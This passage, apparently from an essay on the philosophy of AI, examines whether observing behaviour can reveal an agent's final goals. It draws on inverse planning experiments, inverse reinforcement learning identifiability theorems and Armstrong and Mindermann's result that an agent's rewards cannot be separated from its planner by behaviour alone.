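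Each of 100 participants saw eight of 16 scenarios. The video paused at several points, and participants typed in as many guesses as they liked and removed any that no longer seemed likely.

The researchers compared these guesses with three programs. The first uses inverse planning to calculate the probability of every candidate word. The second proposes words that would complete what is already in a tower, much as a phone completes a half-typed word, without inverse planning. The third combines the two. It proposes a few words after each move, checks how well each one explains all the moves so far, and drops those that explain them badly.

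Suppose the builder puts "i" on top of "n" and "k". Towers read from top to bottom, so she may be spelling "pink". Then she puts "t" on top of the "p" block. "Pink" would still complete the tower, and the second program may well keep proposing it. But a builder who wanted to spell "pink" would have had no reason to cover the "p", so the third program drops the word. People made this kind of inference too.

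Zhi-Xuan and colleagues measured how similar the programs' answers were to people's by dividing the overlap between the two sets of probabilities by their union, so that identical answers would score 1. The combined program scored between 0.33 and 0.36, depending on how many words it tracked, and did best with two. Considering every word scored 0.31, and completing towers without inverse planning scored between 0.30 and 0.32. These gaps are small, although the combined program also matched people best on three other measures of similarity. None of the programs matched people as well as people matched each other, since the guesses of two groups of participants scored 0.44 when compared.

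Some of the scenarios were garden paths, in which the first few moves suggest a plausible but wrong word and turn out to be only steps towards the right one. In one, both people and the combined program still gave a lot of weight to "atom" and "custom" at the eighth move. People generally held on to their wrong guesses longer than the program did when it could track many words at once. This is a small example of mistaking a means for part of the end, and more behaviour corrects it because the builder's later moves fit one word and not the other.

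Observers can also miss a word because they never think of it. In another scenario, the word was "chump", but the moves made "jump" and "hump" seem likely, and most people didn't think of "chump" until the last move. The program that considered every word gave "chump" a significant probability earlier, even though its prior for such an uncommon word was low.

### When is a word finished?

Suppose the tower now reads "ink" and an unused "p" is on the table. The builder might be finished, or one block short of "pink". Each of her moves made equal sense for either word, so an observer who started with even odds between them still has even odds.

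The list of allowed words can determine whether the builder seems to have finished, even if her tower stays the same. If the researchers had set a minimum of four letters, "ink" could not have been her goal, and an observer who knew the rule would be certain that she had more to do. If their dictionary had left out "pink" and every other word ending in "ink" that the blocks could spell, the program that considers every word would infer that she had finished.

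Watching what she does next seems like a better way to find out. Suppose someone who had finished would certainly leave the blocks alone for the next ten seconds, and someone spelling "pink" would do so one time in ten. If she leaves them alone, the odds move from even to 10 to 1 in favour of "ink". This inference requires the observer to know that she was free to carry on. If the video has paused, the blocks will stay still whichever word she has in mind, and the odds remain even. In the experiment, the researchers chose when to pause the video, so participants could not infer from a pause whether a word was complete.

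The same applies to the mazes, where an alien is penalised for standing still anywhere except at its goal. A learner will therefore infer that an alien that stays on one square for a long time has reached its goal. The learner will infer the same about an alien that is waiting for someone, unless waiting is one of the learner's hypotheses.

Even if the observer knows that the builder has finished, this shows only that she meant to spell "ink". She might be leaving a note for a housemate who is about to go shopping, but nobody playing Block Words could give that answer, because the rules ask for a word.

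### Programs that extend their own hypotheses

Kautz considered letting his system add to its own list by building new plans, linking the effects of one plan to the preconditions of another. He decided against it because this could produce infinitely many plans and he had no way to control the search. In his thesis, he suggests that the system hand over to a learning component when recognition fails.

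Language models have since made it easier to come up with new hypotheses. *AutoToM* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that uses one to build a model of an agent for each question about the agent's mind. The system starts with a simple model, containing perhaps a goal and an action. The language model proposes possible values for each variable and estimates how probable they are, so nobody has to list the possible goals for each new situation. If the answer is too uncertain, the system adds another variable, such as a belief, or considers more of the agent's earlier actions.

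This removes one way in which a designer's list can cause mistakes, because a system that can add beliefs doesn't have to explain every wrong turn as noise or an odd desire. But Kautz's proposal and AutoToM both extend the model when it fails to explain the behaviour or gives an uncertain answer, and stopping the chain too early may cause neither problem. A learner that treats bread as the worker's final goal can predict her trips to the bakery accurately and assign that goal a high probability, so nothing prompts it to extend the model to include what the bread is for.

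The designer could still have the program look for further ends by allowing chains of any length above the bread and giving each one a prior. Suppose the prior is one half that bread is the final goal, one quarter that bread is for the sake of one further thing, one eighth that there are two further things, and so on. If all the hypotheses predict the same behaviour at the bakery, the probability that bread is the final goal stays at one half. If the designer had instead made each longer chain nine tenths as likely as the one before, that probability would start and remain at one tenth. Even with infinitely many hypotheses, the answer depends on how quickly the prior falls as the chains get longer.

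A system that gets its hypotheses from a language model also has a top level built in, though it is harder to see. The model proposes the kinds of goals people mention when they write about what someone is doing. People usually write that a woman went to the bakery for bread, without adding that she wanted bread to avoid being hungry. Stopping there might be sensible if the way people explain actions is a good guide to their ends, but the system didn't learn to stop there from watching the woman.

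Larger hypothesis spaces reduce the dependence on assumptions wherever the new hypotheses predict different behaviour from the old ones. The subgoal model beat the fixed-goal model because some aliens took detours, and with a longer word list, the builder's next move can be evidence for or against "pink". Where the new hypotheses predict the same behaviour, the dependence only shifts from the list of goals to the prior over them, the process that proposes them, or the rule for when to stop looking.

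### A test for instrumental values

In Block Words, the researchers knew the right answer because they had designed the builder's moves around it. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, study a case where nobody knows the answer in advance. They ask language models to choose between pairs of outcomes and use the choices to estimate a utility for each outcome, a number for how much the model prefers it. They also test whether these utilities have the structure of means and ends. In short scenarios where some states lead to others with given probabilities, they check whether a model's utility for each state behaves like the total reward expected from it. They report that larger models tend to fit this pattern better.

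Suppose that working hard leads to a promotion three times in four, and that a model assigns a utility of 8 to being promoted and 2 to not being promoted. If working hard matters only for what it leads to, and there is no discounting, its utility should be 0.75 × 8 + 0.25 × 2 = 6.5. A utility of 6.5 therefore suggests that the model treats hard work as a means, while a utility of 9 suggests that it also assigns hard work some value of its own.

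This comparison works only if rewards are limited to terminal states. If working hard could have its own reward, a reward of 2.5 would explain the 9, and a suitable reward would explain any other number. The people who write the scenarios therefore have to decide which states are terminal. In this scenario, being promoted is terminal because the scenario ends there. In another, a promotion could lead to a higher salary, and a model's utility of 8 for being promoted might exactly match the value predicted from the salary. The same model could pass both tests, with promotion as an end in the first and a means in the second.

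## What behaviour across many environments can identify

People who think that behaviour settles which goals are final can accept that the worker's daily routine doesn't show whether she wants bread or payday, and reply that we can watch her in more than one setting. Researchers have turned this reply into theorems with exact conditions, and these theorems make it stronger than the single-environment argument would suggest.

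### How much one environment leaves open

In *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2000), Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell asked which reward functions fit an agent who plans perfectly in one environment. Their theorem, which Amin and Singh restate, requires that in every state the agent's action be worth at least as much as any alternative, assuming that she acts as usual afterwards. A constant reward, such as zero everywhere, always meets this condition because it makes all actions equally good, so it fits any behaviour the observer might see.

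Kim, Shiragur and colleagues (2021), in *Reward Identification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, argue that this example makes the problem look more hopeless than it is. The example doesn't fit an agent who makes mistakes at a known rate, such as the worker. If nothing mattered to her, she would buy bread only half the time.

Cao and colleagues found every reward function that fits an agent of this kind. Their agent gets a small bonus for varying her choices, so she usually takes the better action but not always. If π(a|s) is the probability that she takes action a in state s, and s′ is the state that comes next, then:

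R(s, a) = (1/β) log π(a|s) + v(s) − γ × (expected v(s′))

Here v can be any function that gives each state a number. Whichever v the learner picks, the formula produces a reward function that predicts the agent's behaviour perfectly, and v is the agent's value function under those rewards.

This freedom exists because the worker's reward function contains four numbers, one for each of her two actions in each of two states. Watching her gives only two measurements: how often she works and how often she buys bread. That leaves one free number for each state.

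The worker plans a little differently from Cao and colleagues' agent, because she doesn't allow for her own future mistakes. In her case, the log term compares each action with the one she takes most often. Otherwise the formula is the same, and it gives:

- buying bread: v(money)
- keeping the money: 0.1 × v(money) − 1
- working: v(no money) − 0.9 × v(money)
- resting: 0.1 × v(no money) − 0.9

Setting v(no money) to 9 gives the same rewards as potential shaping did. They range from those of a worker who wants only bread, when v(money) is 10, to those of one who likes payday, when v(money) is 0. The worker's decision to go to work shows that her wages and everything that follows from them are worth more to her than resting. It doesn't show how much of that worth belongs to the wages themselves, so choosing v means assuming an answer.

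No estimator can avoid this, as *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) points out, but a learner can still use a rule to choose a v. *Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses a least-squares rule to define a single reward function to estimate, and *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses priors that favour sparse or low-rank rewards. Both the rule and the priors are assumptions made by the learner, so anyone who thinks that behaviour decides which goals are final needs a different kind of data.

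### Patience, deadlines and rewards on states

Suppose the observer finds a second worker who wants the same things but is less patient, with a discount factor of 0.5. If both workers want bread, waiting a day halves its value to the second worker. Buying is worth 10 to her and keeping the money is worth 5, so she buys 99.3% of the time. If both like payday, buying is worth 0 and keeping the money is worth −1, however patient she is, so she buys 73% of the time. Between these two cases, if b is the reward for buying bread, buying is worth 1 + 0.4b more to her than keeping the money, so the observer can work out b from how often she buys.

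Cao and colleagues give the exact condition for this to work. Let w be a change that the learner might make to v when explaining the first agent, and w̃ a change to v when explaining the second. Both changes must alter the shared reward function in the same way:

w(s) − γ × (expected w(s′)) = w̃(s) − γ̃ × (expected w̃(s′)), for every state s and action a

The expectation on the right uses the second agent's environment, and γ̃ is her discount factor. If the equation can hold only when w or w̃ is constant, the two policies either determine the reward function up to an added constant or show that no single reward function fits both agents. There are usually many more equations than unknowns, so the condition isn't very hard to satisfy.

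It is harder to use in practice. If the second worker's discount factor were 0.89, she would buy bread 75% of the time under one hypothesis and 73% under the other, and the observer would need about two thousand observations to tell the hypotheses apart with much confidence. Cao and colleagues warn about such cases, in which small errors in estimating a policy become large errors in the reward. The observer also has to know both discount factors and that the two workers want the same things, even though their goals are what the observer is trying to learn.

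People may not have a discount factor in this sense. Skalse and Abate (2025), in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*, study agents who divide a reward t steps away by 1 + t, which fits human choices better. In their example, someone can buy a gym membership (−1), then exercise (−16), then enjoy the benefits (30). Beforehand, the plan is worth −1 − 8 + 10 = 1, so she joins. Once she is at the gym, exercising is worth −16 + 15 = −1, so she goes home. Skalse and Abate prove that such agents' behaviour generally doesn't reveal enough about their rewards to work out which policy would be best for them.

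A deadline can help identify which goals are final, just as a second agent can. Suppose the worker has money and only one decision left. If she wants bread, buying is worth 10 and keeping the money is worth 0, so she almost always buys. If she likes payday, buying is worth 0 and keeping the money is worth −1, and she still buys 73% of the time. Her last choice depends only on rewards because she can't use the money later.

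Kim and colleagues prove a general version for deterministic environments with a known starting point, in which the agent can get from any situation to any other. If each action in each state has the same reward at every time, and the horizon is long enough, the agent's behaviour fixes all of these rewards up to a constant, as long as no whole number greater than one divides the length of every loop it can make. A single place where the agent can stay put is enough to meet this last condition, because it creates a loop of length one. They therefore advise a neuroscientist studying a mouse's preferences to build a maze in which the mouse can stand still. The assumption that rewards stay the same is essential, because the formula for rewards that can change with time, given in *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning*, contains a free function v for each moment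 before the deadline.

The learner could instead assume that rewards depend only on the state. Justin Fu, Katie Luo and Sergey Levine proposed conditions under which this identifies the reward function (2018), and Cao and colleagues later corrected them. In a deterministic environment, two states are linked if the agent could go to either of them from the same state. Behaviour fixes the rewards up to an added constant if and only if a chain of such links connects all the states. The worker's example meets this condition, because from no money she can reach money or stay where she is, and from money she can reach bread or stay where she is. An environment that always alternates between mornings and evenings would not meet it. With a discount factor of 0.9, the learner could add 0.9 to the reward for every morning and subtract 1 from the reward for every evening without changing the agent's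 behaviour.

Cao and colleagues show that many policies fit no reward function that depends only on states, so behaviour can sometimes refute the assumption that rewards take this form. But the behaviour of a worker who likes payday does fit such a function, so the learner gets no sign that it has assumed the wrong reward class.

### Making bread free

Suppose the bakery starts giving a loaf to anyone who has no money. The worker can now take a loaf, go to work, or rest. If she wants bread, these options are worth 10, 9 and 9, so she takes the loaf 58% of the time. If she likes payday and gets nothing from bread, they are worth 0, 9 and 8.1, and she takes the loaf about once in 11,000 mornings. If she likes both, with a reward of 5 for bread, she takes it about 1% of the time. Seeing her take one free loaf therefore multiplies the odds of bread against payday by more than six thousand, even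 though years of her earlier behaviour could not separate these hypotheses.

This is the strongest evidence so far for the view that behaviour decides which goals are final. The observer broke the link between money and bread and watched which one the worker went for, so he didn't need to adjust the prior or ask her anything.

One rival hypothesis remains. In the payday hypothesis, buying bread has a reward of 0, but this could be the sum of 10 for the loaf and −10 for parting with the money. A worker who likes payday and bread but hates paying will take a free loaf exactly as often as the worker who wants only bread. To distinguish them, the bakery has to extend its offer to people who have money, by delivering a loaf to anyone who waits. The worker who wants only bread doesn't mind whether she buys a loaf or waits for the delivery. The one who hates paying gets 0 by buying and −1 + 10 =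 9 by waiting, so she nearly always waits. Cao and colleagues' condition fails for the original offer and holds for the extended one, so it matters where the environments differ as well as how much.

Even with the larger offer, we can't distinguish a worker who enjoys each day with bread from one who dislikes each day without it. The difference is the added constant that the theorem leaves open. A reward of 1 for every day with bread, forever, is worth 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10, which is what the loaf was worth before. Both workers think a day with bread is better by 1 than a day without, and the hypotheses differ only in which day has a reward of zero. Amin and Singh say that such differences concern how we represent a reward function, and I see no reason to think they hide a further goal.

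The result also assumes that rewards depend only on the state and the action, not on where the action leads. If rewards can depend on the next state too, potential shaping can hide the worker's goals however the environment changes, as long as her discount factor stays the same. The learner could assign one reward to keeping her money when that leads to more waiting and another when it leads to bread. So even in the most favourable case, the theorem needs a restriction on the reward class that doesn't come from watching her.

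### An experimenter who can build any environment

Amin and Singh imagine an experimenter who can decide where every action leads. Their agent plans perfectly and has rewards only on states. The experimenter first pairs up the states and lets the agent either stay in its current state or move to that state's partner. The agent's choice shows which of the two has the higher reward. Each experiment tests all the pairs at once and eliminates half of the candidates. By pairing the remaining states again and repeating the test, the experimenter soon finds the best state, and can find the worst in the same way.

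In each of the other states, he then offers her a choice between staying there for ever and taking a gamble that puts her in either the best state or the worst one for ever. If she is indifferent when the chance of the best state is 30%, her current state has a reward of 0.3, on a scale where the worst state is 0 and the best is 1. By adjusting the chance, the experimenter can measure every reward as precisely as he likes. Doubling the number of states adds only a couple of experiments.

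The method works because a state that lasts for ever has no consequences. The experimenter can offer the worker money that she will always have and can never spend. If she prefers it to having nothing, she can't want it for what it will buy. Philosophers often ask us to imagine something without its effects and judge whether we value it for itself. Here the experimenter observes a choice instead.

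Amin and Singh accept that no real experimenter has such power, so they also consider one who can only build walls in a maze. In their example, an agent always takes the shortest route to square x, and some of those routes pass through square y. She may only be passing through y, or she may also want to visit it. A maze with different walls can show that y has a reward of its own. In another maze, she goes to y when it is at most 4 steps away and x is at least 11 steps away, which shows roughly how the two rewards compare.

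They tested this on simulated agents in a grid of 100 squares, with a reward of 10 on one square, 1 on five others and 0 on the rest. When the learner saw only one maze, even the best method they tried was off by more than 5, on average, on the square it got most wrong. They prove that a learner that always chooses the most informative available maze needs only a logarithmic factor more mazes than the best possible strategy.

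More recent papers study what an observer can learn without choosing each environment freely. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) describes two grids with the same kinds of square but different layouts. Unlimited feedback in the first layout leaves an ambiguity that can cause failures in the second, while feedback in the second gives a reward function that works in both. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2026) combines several imperfect demonstrators. Each demonstrator's behaviour rules out the reward functions under which it would be worse than her declared level of imperfection allows. Adding demonstrators never enlarges the set of remaining reward functions, and the paper gives an exact test for when a new demonstrator shrinks it.

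An observer might not need to identify the reward function to predict what someone will do in new environments. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports a 2022 proof that sufficiently independent environments guarantee successful transfer even without full identification. A learner's success in new environments therefore doesn't show that it has assigned the reward correctly, which weakens an argument that defenders of behaviour might otherwise use.

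### What each kind of evidence is good for

Skalse and colleagues provide a general way to decide when ambiguity about the reward function matters. The evidence is sufficient to answer a learner's question if any two reward functions that would produce exactly the same evidence also give the same answer.

The table applies this to unlimited evidence from a single environment. The last column is about finding the best policy for the agent in that environment.

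| Evidence | What it leaves open | Enough to find the best policy? |
|---|---|---|
| Action values | How an action's average reward divides among its chance outcomes | Yes |
| Noisy choices with known β | The same, plus potential shaping | Yes |
| A perfect planner's choices | Any change that keeps the same actions best | Yes |
| Noisy comparisons of complete runs | Shaping that treats all starting points alike, and steps she can't reach | Yes |
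| Noisy comparisons of any fragments | Only rewards for impossible steps | Yes |
| Error-free comparisons of any fragments | At least the scale of rewards, and sometimes more | Not always, if outcomes depend on chance |

Oddly, noisy comparisons can be more informative than perfect ones, because the rate of mistakes shows how strongly someone prefers an option.

Someone who only wants to help the worker carry out her usual plan can use almost any of this evidence without knowing whether bread or payday is her final goal. Much less of it can show which of the two she wants for its own sake. The bread and payday hypotheses belong to the same group for noisy choices, even though they differ on her final goal. Most of the field's practical successes therefore provide little evidence about whether a learner can identify final goals.

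The learner can also tolerate less ambiguity when the environment changes. Earlier, the bakery had bread on half of the worker's visits, and her action values couldn't show whether she wanted bread or an empty shelf. Now suppose the shelves are always full. A visit then has a reward of 10 if she wants bread and 0 if she wants an empty shelf. Skalse and colleagues prove that if rewards can depend on the next state, action values from the old environment place no limit on the average reward for an action whose results have changed. The observer therefore has to watch her in the new environment as well.

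### What the agent expects

Free bread reveals the worker's goals only if she knows that it is free. If she thinks she still has to pay the baker, she will go to work as usual, and an observer who overlooks her mistake will conclude that she likes payday.

Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, show how much an unknown belief can matter even when the goal is known. They imagine a medical AI that has learned exactly how two treatments affect its patients and chooses whichever gives the better average outcome. Doctors then want to use it for patients who also take a drug that fixes their blood pressure. Two models of how blood pressure affects the outcome fit everything the AI has done and seen, but the better treatment for the new patients depends on which model the AI believes. On a scale from −1 to 1, an observer can narrow the AI's preference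 for the second treatment over the first to between −0.4 and 0.8, but can't rule out either choice.

Bellot and colleagues give an exact condition for when an observer can rule out a decision in advance. Roughly, this is easier if the new circumstances were already common in the old environment. For the worker, a bakery that has sometimes given away bread is a better test than one that never has, because she has had a chance to learn what to expect.

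Other theorems show how to infer an agent's beliefs from its behaviour. *Math for AI safety* (2026) describes work in which the observer already knows the agent's goals. If the agent does well enough across many altered versions of an environment, the observer can recover an approximate causal model of that environment from its choices. Another result uses goals that chain together n smaller goals, and the error in each recovered probability shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. So an observer who knows either the agent's goals or its beliefs can infer the other from behaviour in varied situations. Learning both at once is harder, and harder still when the observer doesn't know how the agent plans.

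*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) lists the requirements for an experiment like Amin and Singh's: the observer must see everything relevant and be able to design environments freely, and the agent must pursue its goal optimally and generalise perfectly to each new environment. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, don't expect anyone to remove all the ambiguity in practice, except perhaps in very narrow domains. These limits on observers are serious, but they don't refute the claim that behaviour could in principle decide which goals are final.

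### Ends that are not on the list

A more basic objection applies even if the observer has unlimited power and knows exactly what the agent believes. Every theorem in this section starts with a fixed list of states. Cao and colleagues compare environments that have the same states and actions. Amin and Singh count two reward functions as equivalent if they produce the same behaviour in every environment with that list of states. The theorems therefore show which of the listed states an agent wants, provided the list contains her final goals.

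Suppose the worker wants bread only for dinner with her friends, and dinner isn't on the list. In every test so far, she behaves like someone who wants bread for its own sake. She takes free loaves 58% of the time and doesn't mind whether she buys one or waits for a delivery. Amin and Singh's experimenter removes only the consequences of bread that he knows about, even if he offers her bread for ever and believes he has removed them all. If she expects dinner to follow, her choice still includes the value of dinner.

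*Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (2026) quantifies this kind of limit. If a hundred goals lead to only two patterns of behaviour, watching someone can supply at most one bit of information about her goal. Better experiments can increase the number of patterns, but only by changing something that makes the goals lead to different behaviour.

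He may do so by accident. If the worker's friends leave town, a loaf no longer leads to dinner, and she has no reason to prefer taking one to working or resting. She used to walk in 58% of the time and now does so a third of the time, although nothing on the observer's list has changed. No reward function on the listed states fits both percentages, so the observer learns that something is missing from his list. Cao and colleagues' theorem allows for this result, because they prove that the shared reward function is either identified or doesn't exist.

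An unlisted end therefore stays hidden as long as bread leads to it equally well in every environment the observer tries and nothing else in those environments affects it. Each additional environment might break one of these conditions and expose the hidden end, whereas watching for longer at the bakery could never help.

### Unconceived alternatives in science

A defender of behaviour can reply that every science works this way. Astronomers had excellent evidence for Newton's theory of gravity before anyone had thought of Einstein's. That evidence favoured Newton's theory over the known alternatives, but could not have ruled out one that nobody had proposed. Philosophers of science call this the problem of unconceived alternatives. Few people conclude from it that the physicist's hypothesis space, and not the evidence, decides how the planets move. The usual response is that scientists should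 test theories in new conditions, take anomalies seriously and stay open to better ideas, and an observer of the worker can do the same.

This reply works against a sceptic who proposes a further end that would not change behaviour in any environment. A physicist can likewise add an undetectable substance to any theory, and nobody thinks this undermines physics. The reply also protects ordinary claims about what people want. Discovering that she wants bread for the sake of dinner doesn't refute the claim that she wants bread, just as discovering atomic nuclei didn't refute what chemists knew about salt.

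But to call a goal final is to claim that the chain of goals ends there, just as to call a particle elementary is to claim that it has no parts. Physicists could be right about nearly everything atoms do and still be wrong to think that atoms have no parts. Similarly, an observer could predict the worker's behaviour in a thousand environments and still be wrong that she wants bread for its own sake, because she might want it for a dinner that the observer never listed as a possible goal. One such omission is enough to make the claim false, so claims about finality are more vulnerable to unconceived alternatives than most scientific claims.

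Claims that a goal is final also have a worse track record than claims that a particle is fundamental. Most of the things people pursue each day, such as money, tickets, appointments and clean shirts, turn out to serve something else when we learn more about them. So an observer who has found an apparently final goal has good reason to suspect that it serves a further one. He may also be unable to check. A physicist can build a more powerful accelerator, but nobody can send the worker's friends away to see whether she still wants bread, and someone who knows she is in an experiment may behave differently.

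In other ways, goals are easier to work out than physics, because the possible ends of a human life are fairly familiar and most observers have pursued many of them. The worker can also suggest an end that the observer missed, though her answer doesn't prove that it is final. But *From Theory of Mind to Theory of Environment* (2026) argues that when people try to understand someone who is acting on a false belief, they consider only goals they already know. This works well for understanding neighbours, but less well for an agent whose goals may be unlike any human's.

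Behaviour across many environments can support a claim that specifies the conditions tested, such as that the worker still wants bread when it is free, when she isn't hungry and when nobody is coming to dinner. Each test removes one reason for wanting bread as a means to something else. The observer will usually stop when he can't think of another reason worth testing, and that judgement depends on what he already believes people want.

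## When the agent's way of planning is unknown too

An observer can tell what the worker wants from her response to free bread only if he knows how she plans. When she took the loaf, he concluded that she wanted bread because he assumed she usually picks the action worth more to her. Without that assumption, he has to infer both what she wants and how she acts on it from her behaviour alone.

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that an observer can't separate an agent's goals from its way of planning using behaviour alone. This is the main objection to the view that enough behaviour decides which goals are final, because the proof assumes the observer already knows what the worker would do in every situation, so watching her for longer would teach him nothing.

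### Many ways to split a policy

Armstrong and Mindermann define a planner as a function that takes a reward function and returns a policy. A planner p and a reward function R explain the worker's policy π if:

p(R) = π

The worker's planner is how she acts on her wants, including her foresight, habits and mistakes. So far, she has looked ahead and made mistakes at a known rate.

Their first theorem is that for any policy and any reward function, some planner turns the reward function into the policy. The one-line proof uses a planner that returns the worker's actual policy whatever reward function it receives. So she could want bread, payday or an empty stomach and behave in exactly the same way.

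Some of the pairs that fit her behaviour are what Armstrong and Mindermann call degenerate:

- In the indifferent pair, every reward is 0, and the planner returns her policy anyway.
- In the greedy pair, the reward is 1 for whatever she actually does and 0 for anything else. The planner looks only at the next reward and takes the largest.
- In the anti-greedy pair, the reward is −1 for whatever she does and 0 for anything else. The planner takes the smallest next reward, so she always does what she likes least.

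Under the greedy pair, every action is an end rather than a means, because a planner that considers only the next step can't take that step for the sake of a later one. The worker works for the sake of working and buys bread for the sake of buying it. Her wages pay for the bread, but she didn't earn them for that purpose.

Armstrong and Mindermann's agents always do the same thing in the same situation, but the worker sometimes slips. To match her percentages, we can give the greedy planner the same rate of slips and set the rewards at 0.9 for working, 1 for buying bread, and 0 for resting or keeping the money. The 0.9 and 1 are the differences between her action values when bread is her only final goal (9 − 8.1 and 10 − 9). The greedy pair therefore represents the usefulness of working as a reward for working. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) points out that AI researchers use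 "reward" sometimes for what is desirable in itself and sometimes for what is instrumentally valuable.

The observer can also reverse any account of what the worker wants. He changes the sign of every reward and assumes she seeks the worst result as skilfully as she sought the best in the original account. In the reversed account, she hates bread and plans ahead to make sure she gets it.

| Pair | Rewards other than 0 | How she plans | Role of money |
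|---|---|---|---|
| Bread is final | 10 for bread | Looks ahead, usually picks the best | A means to bread |
| Indifferent | None | Follows her policy regardless | None |
| Greedy | 0.9 for working, 1 for buying | Looks one step ahead, usually picks the best | None |
| Anti-greedy | −0.9 for working, −1 for buying | Looks one step ahead, usually picks the worst | None |
| Bread, reversed | −10 for bread | Looks ahead, usually picks the worst | A means to what she hates |

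Every row predicts that she works 71% of the time and buys bread 73% of the time.

### Why more environments do not help

The worker's choices when bread is free seem at first to be evidence against the greedy pair. On those mornings, she takes a loaf 58% of the time and is otherwise equally likely to work or rest. The greedy pair gives working a reward 0.9 higher than resting, so it wrongly predicts that she will work more often than she rests.

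The observer can make the greedy pair fit her behaviour again by adding the price of bread to his description of each state. He then assigns her a reward of 1 for taking a loaf on a free-bread morning and 0 for working or resting, and the pair again predicts 58%. The indifferent pair needs no change, because its planner returns whatever policy she has.

The theorem applies to any policy, and an agent's behaviour in a thousand environments is still a single policy that covers more situations. The results for known planners avoid this problem because they assume a particular way of planning before comparing the agent's behaviour across environments.

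If an observer rejects the greedy pair because rewriting its rewards for every new bakery makes it too complicated, the observer is relying on a preference for simplicity as well as on behaviour.

### Why simplicity does not settle it

Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, which is the length of the shortest program that produces a description of something. They then argue as follows:

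1. A program for any pair that fits the worker can be turned into a program for her policy by adding a short instruction to run the planner on the reward function.
2. A program for her policy can be turned into a program for any of the degenerate pairs by adding another short instruction, such as "reward her for doing this".
3. So each degenerate pair is at most c bits longer than the simplest pair that fits, where c is the length of the added instructions.

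Suppose the observer has watched the worker in a thousand environments. The greedy pair can still be described briefly, without listing everything the worker did. The observer can define its reward as 1 for whatever someone who wants bread and plans ahead would do, which is only slightly longer than saying "she wants bread and plans ahead". Reversing an account also adds little length, since it takes little more than two minus signs.

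These lengths depend on the programming language. A language could use the single symbol "0" for the pair we think is right, which would make that pair as simple as possible. Changing the language changes complexities by at most a constant, but the constant can be as large as we like. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore limit their result to what they call reasonable languages, in which the added instructions take at most c bits.

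Even in a reasonable language, a degenerate pair that is nearly as simple as the simplest pair can still be less likely. Under a prior that halves a hypothesis's probability for every extra bit, a pair that is 10 bits longer starts out about a thousand times less likely. The greedy pair in the last example contains the whole bread explanation and more, so an observer with this prior may still favour bread. A reviewer for NIPS 2018, which accepted the paper, complained that c could be large and asked for an upper limit on it.

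To show that a preference for simplicity favours the wrong pair, Armstrong and Mindermann rely on a conjecture that the pair we would consider reasonable for a real person is much more complex than the simplest pair that fits. A reasonable pair has to specify how biased the person is in every situation. For example, people will pay different amounts for goods after thinking about the last digits of their social security number, and this effect seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. People also disagree about what counts as irrational, and the same person's answer may change with the order of the questions. So a reasonable pair includes judgements that the behaviour doesn't supply.

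This shows that the reasonable pair is complex, but not that anything simpler would produce the same behaviour. Human behaviour is complicated too, and the shortest program for it might use wants and biases to produce it. The degenerate pairs would then have to contain that program, which would make them slightly longer. One reply is that a reasonable pair specifies the size of every bias as well as the person's behaviour. This extra information makes the pair longer unless there is a simple way to calculate the biases from the behaviour. Nobody has found such a calculation or proved that none exists.

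Other measures of simplicity have similar problems. Counting a program's running time doesn't rule out the indifferent pair, which takes about as long to run as the policy. Preferring simple rewards favours the indifferent pair, and preferring simple planners favours the greedy one. Requiring the planner and reward to be about equally complex excludes both pairs but allows mixtures of them.

*Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, a post by one of the paper's authors, contrasts preferences with physics. A physicist can ignore an undetectable addition to her theory because it doesn't change her predictions, but someone who wants to help the worker has to know whether she wants bread or hates it. Suppose an assistant knows only that a loaf is worth either 10 or −10 to the worker. Tossing a coin to decide whether to bring it limits the expected loss to 5, half the loss from a wrong choice,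 and no other rule guarantees less. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a general theorem of this kind. If any reward function is possible, then whatever policy the assistant follows, its loss under some reward function is at least half of the worst possible.

### What the observer could assume

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that the observer needs normative assumptions, which are assumptions about rewards or planners that observation alone can't supply. They think people must already share some, because people often agree about what others want and when others are being irrational. The principles of interpretation that Lewis and Davidson describe may be among these shared assumptions. Armstrong and Mindermann hope that a few such assumptions, together with enough data, will be sufficient.

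The observer could rule out all of the degenerate pairs above by assuming that the worker's rewards affect what she does, that she looks ahead, and that she does better than chance at getting what she wants. But he would have to apply these assumptions to every decision. Otherwise, she might go to work out of habit and plan only at the bakery, in which case she wants the bread but doesn't work in order to get it.

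Asking her doesn't avoid the need for assumptions. If she says she works because she needs bread, her answer is one more action, and the greedy pair can include a reward for saying it. Armstrong (2020) argues in *Learning human preferences* that even adding all our books and everyone's behaviour wouldn't solve the problem. He hopes that a few labelled examples of preferences and biases would teach a learner to treat what people write as evidence about what they want. He also describes a pessimistic case, in which preferences and biases are so entangled that the learner makes large mistakes as soon as it goes beyond its examples.

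*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* proposes assuming resource rationality, the idea that many apparent mistakes come from making good use of limited time and thought, and suggests that this "may avoid" the problem Armstrong and Mindermann found. This assumption counts against the worker who hates bread, since she would be using her limited thought to get what she doesn't want. But it doesn't rule out the greedy worker, who would get as much reward as possible with almost no thought if she never slipped. The observer would also have to restrict the reward class, for example by not allowing a separate reward for every action in every situation.

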